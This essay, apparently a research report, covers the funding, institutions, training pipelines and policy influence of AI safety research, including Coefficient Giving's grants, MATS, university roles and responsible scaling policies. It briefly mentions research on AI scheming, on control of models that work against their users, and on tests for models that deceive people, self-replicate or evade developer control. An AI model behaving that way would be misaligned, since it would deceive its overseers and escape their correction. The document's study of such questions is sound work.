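Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, about 200 times what the whole field spent in 2014. Commitments often cover several years, so grantees will spend this money more slowly. Technical research received $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

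Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, chooses causes by how important they are, how much others neglect them and how much difference money could make. Within a cause, it has tried to spend each extra dollar where it would do the most good. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, points out that grantees don't have to share the funder's strategy under this method, because any project that does enough good for its cost should get the money. With a larger budget, Berger wants his staff to take charge of whole problems, recruit founders and help create new organisations. But he also warns against becoming a "strategic funder" that treats grantees "almost like subcontractors". That is a danger for research on the control problem, because nobody yet knows which approach will work.

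Staff find most grants through their own enquiries, but academics can also answer calls for proposals. A call for technical research accounted for much of the growth in 2025, when the technical team made more than 200 grants. A 2022 round gave $16.6 million to projects on deep learning, and Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* lists researchers at Princeton, Stanford and Toronto among the recipients.

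Approval has become much faster. A typical grant now needs only one person to agree besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking with the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the institute he founded to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. In 2016 it consulted four advisers and eight anonymous reviewers before giving MIRI $500,000. Those reviews took everyone involved a lot of time and settled little, so there is a case for dropping them. But a grantee's prospects now depend more on the opinion of one or two people.

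In 2016 the funder believed that new academic centres were a common part of building a field. Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley's centre five years of money partly because a long commitment would help Stuart Russell to recruit, and it knew of no other funder likely to offer substantial support soon. The three largest grants that it described in 2026 all went outside universities:

- $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research
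- more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack
- $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI

Coefficient Giving does not publish what share of its grant money goes to universities and what share to nonprofits, and the split cannot be inferred from three large grants when there are hundreds of smaller ones. The three grants are consistent with its current aims, however. It encourages grantees to buy more computing power and to pay salaries that can compete with those at AI companies, and both are easier for an independent institute than for a university department.

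Coefficient Giving has also become more willing to be an organisation's only supporter. In 2017 it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It is Resolution's sole funder to start with, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of the $160 million, $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution hopes to find other large donors once it has results.

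### One donor behind several kinds of institution

MIRI, FHI, GovAI, GPI and Russell's centre had different employers and hiring rules, but all five took grants from Open Philanthropy. Each formally decided for itself which research deserved support, but they may have been less independent than they looked because each needed to convince the same few grantmakers. Public funding was not always separate from Open Philanthropy's either, since in 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

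A funder can influence research without giving instructions, because applicants guess what it wants. In 2021 Carla Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a paper criticising the methods of research on existential risk. They wrote that senior scholars had privately told them of fears that people who criticised leading effective altruists would lose funding, including from Open Philanthropy. This second-hand evidence does not prove that any funder punished a critic, but the fear of losing a grant may be enough to stop a scholar from writing the criticism.

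In known cases, disagreeing with a funder has done grantees less harm than might be feared. Open Philanthropy published harsh reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research and then increased its funding for the institute. It also kept funding the Global Priorities Institute while David Thorstad, a researcher there, was attacking the arguments for taking AI risk so seriously. However, Open Philanthropy's staff could easily tolerate arguments in philosophy journals, and neither case shows what would happen to a grantee who threatened something the funder cared about more.

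MIRI's last known grant from Open Philanthropy was in 2020, before it turned to campaigning, though nobody has said publicly that it lost further grants because of the campaign. It could carry on without them because it had reserves, mostly from cryptocurrency investors with no connection to Open Philanthropy.

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the discussion site LessWrong, lost one of its main sources of money in 2024, when Good Ventures decided to stop funding several subjects and communities. The donors made this decision themselves, so the good opinion of Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could not have saved the grant. Lightcone survived on money from Tallinn and many smaller donors. In 2026 its head, Oliver Habryka, announced a grantmaking programme, Lightcone Commons. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn and Moskovitz among the programme's first funders, so the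 break with Moskovitz was evidently not permanent.

An institute can survive the loss of its largest donor if it has savings or a second patron. The evidence comes from a biased sample, though, since projects that never found a funder leave few records. The argument also applies mainly to specialist institutes, because few academic papers on safety acknowledge money from Open Philanthropy.

### Who can stop the work, and how fast

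| Dependence on | Who can stop a line of research | How | A known case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A donor | The donor, or its grantmakers | Declining to renew; failing to pay | Usually one to five years' notice, but a few days at FTX |
| A faculty | Senior academics and administrators | Refusing posts, grants or new contracts | FHI: freeze in 2020, closure in 2024 |
| A state | Ministers, agency heads or legislators | Cancelling grants or a whole programme | In spring 2025 the US National Science Foundation cancelled more than 1,000 grants within weeks |
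| A company | Executives | Moving staff or computing power | OpenAI set up a team on controlling superintelligence in July 2023 and dissolved it in May 2024 |

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured, to be used over four years. The team lasted ten months, less than a typical grant. The company also owned the team's unpublished work, whereas an institute that loses a donor keeps its results and can take them to another.

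Governments can act as quickly as companies, but they usually have to do it in public. Researchers can also sometimes challenge a government's decisions, whereas nobody could have sued Good Ventures for changing its mind. In 2025 a federal court restored many of the cancelled grants to researchers at the University of California.

A faculty acts more slowly than funders do, but its power is harder to escape. Another donor can replace one who withdraws, but no new donor could have ended Oxford's freeze on FHI. Either the donors or the faculty can therefore end the work of a university institute that lives on gifts, whereas an independent institute depends only on its donors. Professors with permanent posts are the best protected.

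### Newer money

The best-known government scheme is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Staff shortlisted 101 and helped the applicants improve their plans, then expert reviewers and a moderation board chose 60 to receive an average of about £450,000 each. The winners include economists at Yale and MIT, two Stanford researchers who want to make training more predictable, and LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

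The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is only partly publicly funded. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a gift of $7.5 million (£5.6 million), about a fifth of the total. Anthropic and Microsoft also back the scheme, Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing, and Canada's AI safety institute promised up to $1 million through the research organisation CIFAR. Companies that give this way do not choose the winners, which protects researchers' independence better than direct grants would. The scheme is less separate from the field's other funders. Schmidt Sciences also contributes, and the institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the head of Redwood Research among the advisers who guide the scheme's direction.

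At the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift, £27 million is about $36 million, roughly a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. The scheme may also have been a one-off. In February the UK government promised a second round in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the UK AI Security Institute expected to open it in the summer. The institute now thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, but expects to offer other academic grants.

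Members of the team that ran the Alignment Project left to found Resolution. *Resolution (fka Sequent)* names Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, among the founders. Nobody has publicly connected this with the missing second round, and the government may have had other reasons. But the people who distributed £27 million from about sixteen backers now have more than four times as much from a single backer, partly for grants to other researchers.

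Other science agencies have done less, or at least published less. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million in 2024 for work on mathematical guarantees about AI systems. The National Science Foundation funds many individual projects, but there seems to be no total for AI safety spending in 2025 or 2026, in America or elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, gave $10 million to 27 projects in 2025, mainly in universities, and may give $20 million in 2026. Its wider AI programme also tries to make AI more capable.

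*AI safety funder bulletin* gives these estimates, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Five smaller funders | 19 | About 30 |

Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% to about 56%, because the other funders' combined giving is growing twice as fast. The figures are rough. The estimate for Longview, which advises rich donors, doubles the figure for its first six months. Some money may be counted twice when one fund gives to another, and the list leaves out governments and the Future of Life Institute. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Without that money, Coefficient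 Giving's share would be about 65%.

Some institutes have already diversified their funding. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded by Russell's former student Adam Gleave, raised more than $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

### Money from the companies

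The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI and owns about 26% of it, so its grants for AI safety would come from an organisation whose wealth depends on the company that most needs watching. The AI Safety Fund, from the AI companies' joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, is smaller, with just over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists the universities of Toronto and Illinois among the recipients. ARM Fund's *The case for independent AI safety funding* objects that this money goes mainly to testing for dangerous abilities, while companies neglect theory and the study of small models. ARM Fund has an interest in saying this because it raises money for independent research, but the AI Safety Fund's recent grants, several of them for cybersecurity tests, fit this description.

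Anthropic could give far more. The company went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Little of the fund may reach safety researchers outside the company. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its AI safety research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving. The fund will be a company that Anthropic owns, not a charitable foundation, so it will not have to give away a minimum each year or file public tax returns (AFP, *From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities.

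Staff donations look more promising for independence, because thousands of people would decide separately. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation-matching scheme, which matched some early staff's donations three to one. Many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

These donors' fortunes would still rise and fall together. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Older donors have also invested in AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, Moskovitz joined it, and FTX invested $500 million the following year. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, but the stake's value still affects how much they can give. Karnofsky,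 who led Open Philanthropy's early work on AI, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading companies lost, say, 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted said that Anthropic's model Claude had put the chance of this at 10%, but thought the real chance was higher. Another suggested that safety funding would matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would advance more slowly. That may be partly true, but companies would keep using the models they already had, and the institutes would have to lay off the people best able to test them.

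The newer money therefore shifts some of the field's dependence from Coefficient Giving to the success of two companies. Evaluators may not be able to receive it. Under METR's current rules on gifts, current Anthropic staff cannot support it directly.

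## Peer review, training and computing power: what universities add and what they cost

Some of the largest recent grants have gone to independent institutes. People in the field disagree about how much this matters, because they disagree about what universities provide that money can't buy elsewhere.

### Publishable problems

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay for the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the case for universities while granting that they are bureaucratic, slow and prone to poor peer review. It argues that having to publish makes researchers turn a general worry into a concrete problem, and that the public relies on universities to tell "knowledge from quackery". Universities also have senior people who can supervise beginners, and the field is short of such supervisors. The essay supports making grant-funded independent research the exception.

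Several readers replied that academic incentives would spoil the work. They argued that researchers who need a steady supply of papers will pick questions they can answer fairly soon with current systems, and may never reach the hard part of the problem. One reader thought universities might solve alignment in 100 years, "but we need it in 10". Another expected that a university with money for a chair in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and add the words "AGI safety" to the press release. This reader did not object to funding a particular project under a professor such as Stuart Russell, which is roughly what Open Philanthropy did at Berkeley.

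Both sides cited research on how neural networks reach their answers. The sceptics pointed out that companies and independent researchers had done most of the work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out what the parts of a network compute. The other side replied that SHAP and LIME, two widely used methods for explaining a model's outputs, came from universities. But these methods estimate which parts of the input affected an answer, and reveal little about what happens inside the network. Both sides can also cite the papers on switching machines off. Berkeley's theorem reached a main conference, while MIRI's list of failed proposals went to a workshop but set the requirements that researchers still use.

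The other common complaint is that peer review is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years". Reviewing is unpaid, and some overworked academics use ChatGPT to do it. Machine-learning researchers across the field therefore post their papers online before review. Many safety researchers outside universities never submit theirs for review. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked some of them why, they said they were too busy, didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, or already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

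The last answer is the most worrying because it has nothing to do with speed. A researcher can post a draft today and also send it to a conference. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists work by Apollo, Redwood Research, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on alignment "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. None of this work had gone through formal peer review. Companies may one day rely on such arguments when deciding whether to release a model, so a few months of outside criticism seems worthwhile.

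Companies also review their own papers, but often for how they make the company look. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee also said that researchers who expected trouble were less willing to start a project. This is one anonymous account, but tenure should largely prevent the problem it describes.

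### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues wrote the best-known academic study of the field, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), while Ahmed was at Princeton. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and its own ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, they argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly) and existential risk have merged into one community, which sustains itself by recruiting people and producing research in ways that reinforce each other.

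The study examined four channels through which the community's ideas spread:

- **Online communities**, including web forums and career advice. A student might join a reading group on *Superintelligence*, find the forums, and choose a job on their advice.
- **Forecasting**, which puts dates and probabilities on advanced AI.
- **Research papers**, many of which circulate on the same forums.
- **Prize competitions**, which pay newcomers to work on questions that the community has chosen.

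Members then take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, so the same ideas reach all three. Ahmed and colleagues argue that outsiders must understand how this culture combines moral conviction with factual claims before they can judge those claims. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* later relied on their study to describe the culture behind much current research and policymaking.

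This description is convincing and fits the earlier history of MIRI and FHI well, but it is less complete as a criticism. The way an idea spread does not determine whether it is true. The study also deliberately did not examine other communities in depth, so it cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other specialisms, most of which also have their own training, meetings and prizes.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one of the two fields, and that about 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. Ethics researchers stayed within their own field almost as much as safety researchers did. Many of these conference papers came from universities,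 so peer review evidently does little to make the two groups work together.

Transformer makes the more practical charge that funders, company staff and nonprofit researchers live and work close together in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and that many are friends or couples. The AI Alignment Forum, where much of their discussion takes place, admits new members only after they have earned the trust of existing ones, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the existing literature and "reinvent" its methods. Another group compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into the animals' signs. The group thought scheming might be a real danger and wanted better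 evidence for it.

The best explanation for this closeness, also from Transformer, is that the field worked almost alone for nearly a decade. Hiring someone familiar is quicker than vetting a stranger, and forum discussions can be more detailed than a referee's report. Some insiders evidently know the risk of groupthink. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked safety researchers to answer from their own worldview rather than defer to others, and to say what big mistakes the community had made. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so the network pays for some criticism of itself.

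The stronger reply is that the description is going out of date. Most of the recent growth in safety papers has come from people with no traceable link to the field's organisations or funders. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that people used to be suspicious of alignment, as they would be of someone recruiting for a religion. She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no trouble finding students for it.

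### How much academics contribute

In 2020 Gavin Leech estimated that academics were contributing to the control of advanced AI on at least the same scale as the dedicated groups, mostly without intending to. Leech counted MIRI, FHI, Russell's centre and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI as dedicated groups, and everyone else in university computer science as academics. There were between 84,000 and 103,000 of these academics working on AI. Leech estimated the relevant share of their work with a short formula:

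relevant share = (C × O + S) × L

Here C is the share of AI research aimed at making systems more capable, O is the part of that research that also makes current systems safer, and S is the share aimed directly at safety. L is the part of all this safety work that would still help with far more advanced AI. Leech assumed that each unit of this incidental work was worth a fifth as much as deliberate work on the problem.

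The following example uses invented values to illustrate the estimate. With 90,000 academics, C at 90%, O at 5%, S at 2% and L at 10%, the relevant share is (0.045 + 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.65%, or 585 people, who count as 117 after the discount. That is about equal to the dedicated field, since a review of its work in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. If L is only 1%, the academic contribution falls to about 12 people. Leech admitted that none of the values was obvious and warned against trusting the average result.

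Critics mainly disputed the discount. They thought the central problems needed people who were trying to solve them, and one estimated that the dedicated groups did about 70% of all work, weighted by value. Leech's own examples gave the critics some support, since Leech listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades but thought that two pieces of work from the dedicated groups in 2019 alone were more significant than any of the nine. The two sides still disagree less than it seems, because a 70% share leaves 30% for people who mostly had other aims.

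Nobody has yet found a good way to measure the value of this research. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, which classified the papers at three large machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this badly and that people sometimes contradicted one another. Researchers also disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simple view that the field includes any research meant to reduce harm from AI, and finds that many safety researchers and organisations talk as if the field were narrower.

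*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found 795 papers on safety and reliability from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 383 from five companies. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities, even though the data left out one OpenAI paper with about 13,000. Using its broader definition, ETO found that Google's safety articles averaged about 200 citations and Carnegie Mellon's about 90. Citations are a poor measure of value, though, because a paper about a famous model may attract more attention than an equally good paper from a university.

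In both recent classifications, few papers address the most direct forms of the control problem. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 safety papers, of which 657 were on interpretability, 34 on scheming and deception, 27 on agent foundations and nine on "control" in the narrow sense of containing a model that may be working against its users. Silva found that control, scheming, tests for dangerous abilities and biological risk together made up 1.3% of safety papers. The same four subjects make up 4.3% of the first list, which includes papers from 2026. Conference counts miss reports and forum posts, where the dedicated groups publish much of their work on these subjects. Universities therefore probably do most of the published safety research, but a much smaller share of the research on keeping control of very capable machines.

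Universities may hold the field together. *What holds AI safety together?*, by doctoral students in social science, maps co-authorship on 200 well-known safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities had more ties to other well-connected institutions. Fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation across the papers, yet they made up over 60% of the most central quarter of the network. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists by academics, which may have favoured universities. A reader pointed out that much safety research comes from fellowship programmes whose mentors come from other institutions. The students replied that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation, so universities may get credit for work done elsewhere.

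### Twelve weeks or five years

A doctorate used to be the normal way into the field. In 2018 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, said that his safety team most lacked people with machine-learning doctorates (Wiblin and Harris, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, 2018). Many beginners now apply first to MATS, a nonprofit fellowship that places them with experienced researchers for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London. Most of the mentors it advertises work at companies or independent institutes.

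| | American doctorate | MATS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About five or six years | 12 weeks |
| Pay | A stipend, roughly a fifth of median technical pay at OpenAI | $6,400 a month, with housing and meals |
| Computing | Depends on the supervisor's grants | Up to $16,000 a month for technical fellows |
| Who selects | A department's admissions committee | MATS staff, then individual mentors |
| Who judges the work | Supervisor, thesis committee and peer reviewers | Mentors; peer reviewers if the fellow submits a paper |

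MATS had trained more than 500 people by June 2026, according to MATS (2026). About 2,200 people applied for that summer's programme and roughly 120 received offers. In MATS's own study of three earlier cohorts, information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A standard coding test helped to predict who got in but not how well they did. MATS concluded that selection from applications is "fundamentally noisy". Part of the problem is unavoidable, since mentors rate only the people who got in, who are already fairly alike.

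MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that about 10% have co-founded organisations, including Apollo. Of the 72 alumni who replied to an earlier MATS survey in 2024, 78% were working on alignment, but only 49% had a job or internship in it and 29% were working independently. Just over half of those eligible did not reply, and they may well have done worse. Of those who replied, 68% had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

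Alumni credit the programme with many of the benefits of a doctorate at a good laboratory. In a 2025 survey, 32 people said it had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CVs, 24 that it had given them professional contacts and 21 that a mentor had written them a reference. The programme can also lead to academic success. Nina Panickssery came in 2023 to work with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic on a project that became an award-winning paper at a leading language-processing conference. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, she then joined Anthropic and began to mentor MATS fellows. This system trains people quickly, but the mentors are also likely employers, and beginners have little reason to question their choice of problems.

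In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Adam Gleave, Russell's former student, argues that the field is short of people who can think of good research projects and lead them, and that independent research and engineering jobs teach these skills badly. Testing an idea can take six months, whereas an experienced supervisor may see at once that it leads nowhere. His critics object that if advanced AI is ten years away, a five-year doctorate uses up half the remaining time. One reader answered that if a doctorate made someone's research three times as good, the five years after it would be worth 15 ordinary years, compared with ten for someone who started at once. On this reckoning, a doctorate is worthwhile if it more than doubles the quality of the work, even if the student achieves nothing along the way. It would not be worthwhile if advanced AI were only four years away,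 because the student would still be doing the doctorate when it arrived.

About 40% of the alumni in the 2024 survey had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, and 20% had a doctorate. Some were partway through a doctorate, including one who had taken an idea from MATS back to Imperial College London for a thesis and another who was pausing to join Anthropic.

### Losing people and renting chips

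Companies also hire the people who would supervise the next doctoral students. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, cite a model based on nearly seven million papers. It estimated that AI researchers with some of the most cited work, about five years into their careers, were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. This figure compares two extremes and does not measure how many people leave, but it suggests that universities lose some of their best researchers just before they would have become senior supervisors.

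Pay is an obvious reason. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years. Academic freedom makes up for some of the difference. Schneier and Sanders cite research showing that companies that let researchers publish can hire them for about 20% less than companies that don't. They want universities to pay students and junior researchers more, limit the growth of star professors' salaries, and compete by protecting people from commercial and political pressure. Recent cuts to federal research funding make that protection harder to promise in America.

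The other attraction is computing power. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Gleave says academic computer science "is not structured to support that". In *Scaling AI safety research w/ Adam Gleave*, Pour describes the work of Gleave's nonprofit, FAR.AI, as too resource-intensive for universities but not ready for commercial use.

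Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley shows what a donor can do about this. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019) records a grant of $1,111,000 over three years, which let Steinhardt fund students. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025) records a grant in May 2025 of $2,587,634, also over three years, for computing power alone. That is about $860,000 a year, more than twice the annual value of the earlier grant. If a top chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, the 2025 grant would pay for about 40 chips running continuously for three years.

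Forty chips are enough to examine or retrain small and medium-sized models, and much interpretability research needs no more. Training a leading model takes about 2,500 times as many. The $860,000 is also modest by the standards of the new fellowships. At MATS's top rate for technical fellows, it would pay for only four or five people's computing for a year, and Steinhardt has to share it among his students and other researchers at Berkeley.

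### Which weaknesses money can cure

Donors can fix the shortage of chips, at least for experiments on models that anyone can download. They can also raise students' stipends and pay for technical staff. Open Philanthropy funded technical staff for Russell's centre through an outside charity. Donors could pay for slow or unfashionable work, such as checking other people's results. But a junior professor would still have to satisfy a tenure committee that may give little credit for it.

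More money will not make a faculty appoint people whose work it does not value, as FHI found when it could not spend its largest grant. Extra funding can pay for more doctoral students only if there are professors to supervise them. New professors take years to train, and they are the people companies most want to hire. A large grant for a few established laboratories may therefore do less than a smaller one that lets several young researchers stay in universities.

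A university cannot simply buy access to unreleased models. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated OpenAI's agents used tokens worth nearly half of what Steinhardt's laboratory can spend on computing in a year. A rich donor could have paid for the tokens, but only OpenAI could let the researchers read its records. Academics who wanted the same access would probably have to accept similar terms, including the company's right to remove confidential material before publication. A doctoral student who based a thesis on such access would be taking a considerable risk.

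## Influence on governments and public debate

Only governments can oblige companies to act on research into the control problem. Researchers have tried to influence governments in four main ways: giving expert evidence, taking government jobs, devising tests that companies and legislators adopt, and campaigning in public.

### Expert evidence

Sandberg names eight FHI researchers whom the UK Parliament invited to speak, including Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Allan Dafoe. Bostrom also spoke at the United Nations in October 2015 about AI and international security, and Dafoe addressed the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office on existential risk, and Britain's prime minister quoted his book *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly. In 2021 FHI staff helped write *Future Proof*, a report on how Britain could prepare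 for extreme risks, and a minister praised it in a speech. These examples are good evidence that politicians listened to FHI researchers, but much weaker evidence that they acted differently as a result.

The influence of Berkeley's centre is harder still to assess. In 2022 Russell reported that it had "advised extensively on draft regulations in the EU and US", but did not name them. The European Union's AI Act, then in draft, was presumably one of them. A European Commission official spent part of a sabbatical at the centre. Nobody can compare the centre's advice with the final rules without knowing what it recommended.

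Independent institutes now get similar invitations. Malo Bourgon of MIRI testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late 2025, and his colleague Aaron Scher spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify limits on AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher on Apollo's board, runs a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) recounts telling a US Senate subcommittee that he saw about a 50% chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028.

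Researchers can get a hearing from governments without a university affiliation, though one may have helped when the subject was unfamiliar. FHI was speaking to parliaments and the UN years before MIRI was, but this is weak evidence because MIRI made little effort to reach politicians until 2023. Kokotajlo's authority comes largely from having worked at OpenAI, and Russell would probably be invited as a textbook author wherever he worked. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials trust the same advice more when it comes from a university.

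### From institutes into government

Jade Leung has worked in most of the kinds of organisation that study the control problem. She took a doctorate in AI governance at Oxford and, according to UKTN (2025), spent almost three years as head of research and partnerships at GovAI, which was then part of FHI. She left for OpenAI in 2021 and became its governance lead. She then joined the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), and became its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she was giving up both full-time posts for personal reasons, but would stay on as the institute's vice-chair and advise the government's AI Taskforce on security.

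Jade Leung had considerable influence on AISI. The government credits her with a leading role in establishing it and building up its research. But her work as adviser went beyond safety. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* emphasised economic growth and the benefits of AI, and ministers later thanked her for helping to set up "AI Growth Zones". A researcher who enters government has to work on what ministers want, which may include faster development of AI.

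Most of AISI's other early leaders came from universities and companies. In the *Third progress report* of February 2024, its chair, Hogarth (2024), named three research directors: Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, both Oxford academics. David Krueger, another academic, had spent six months helping to set up the institute before returning to university work. Hogarth's main measure of progress was the staff's combined years of experience with frontier AI, which had risen from 150 to 168 in two months. This measure favours people from companies, because few institutes or universities had worked on the largest models.

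Some people also came from independent institutes, such as Paul Christiano, who moved from the Alignment Research Center to the US AI Safety Institute. But Leung's route suggests that an institute can have much of its influence through people who left years earlier. FHI closed in 2024, just over a year before Leung, a former researcher there, began advising the prime minister.

### From a test to a law

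The clearest case of a technical idea entering law began at ARC Evals, the team that became METR. In September 2023, a few months after its first tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it proposed that companies adopt "responsible scaling policies". Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, tests its models for those abilities, and stops if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic published the first such policy the same month and thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly with tests of autonomous abilities.

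OpenAI and Google DeepMind then wrote safety frameworks of their own. By February 2024 AISI was planning to test whether models could replicate themselves, deceive people or create more powerful models. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A California law passed that September requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control.

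The proposal became law in only two years, but the law leaves the hardest decision, where to set the thresholds for danger, to each company. A company can revise its thresholds if it publishes the change and its reasons. ARC Evals deserves only part of the credit, because Anthropic's staff developed much of the first policy and researchers at several companies and institutes, including Leung, were proposing similar tests. GovAI's *Jade Leung* lists her as a contributor to *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a paper that argued for testing models for dangerous abilities, which became one of AISI's main jobs.

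### Campaigning for a ban

MIRI wants governments to go much further. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. In an appeal to donors, MIRI said that some journalists had called it a must-read and others had dismissed it, and that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI acknowledged that this influence had yet to produce much action.

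The book describes what governments should prevent, and MIRI's governance team later drafted an agreement on how to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs above 10²² would need its approval and monitoring. These limits are very strict. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" only above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies only above 10²⁶. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum.

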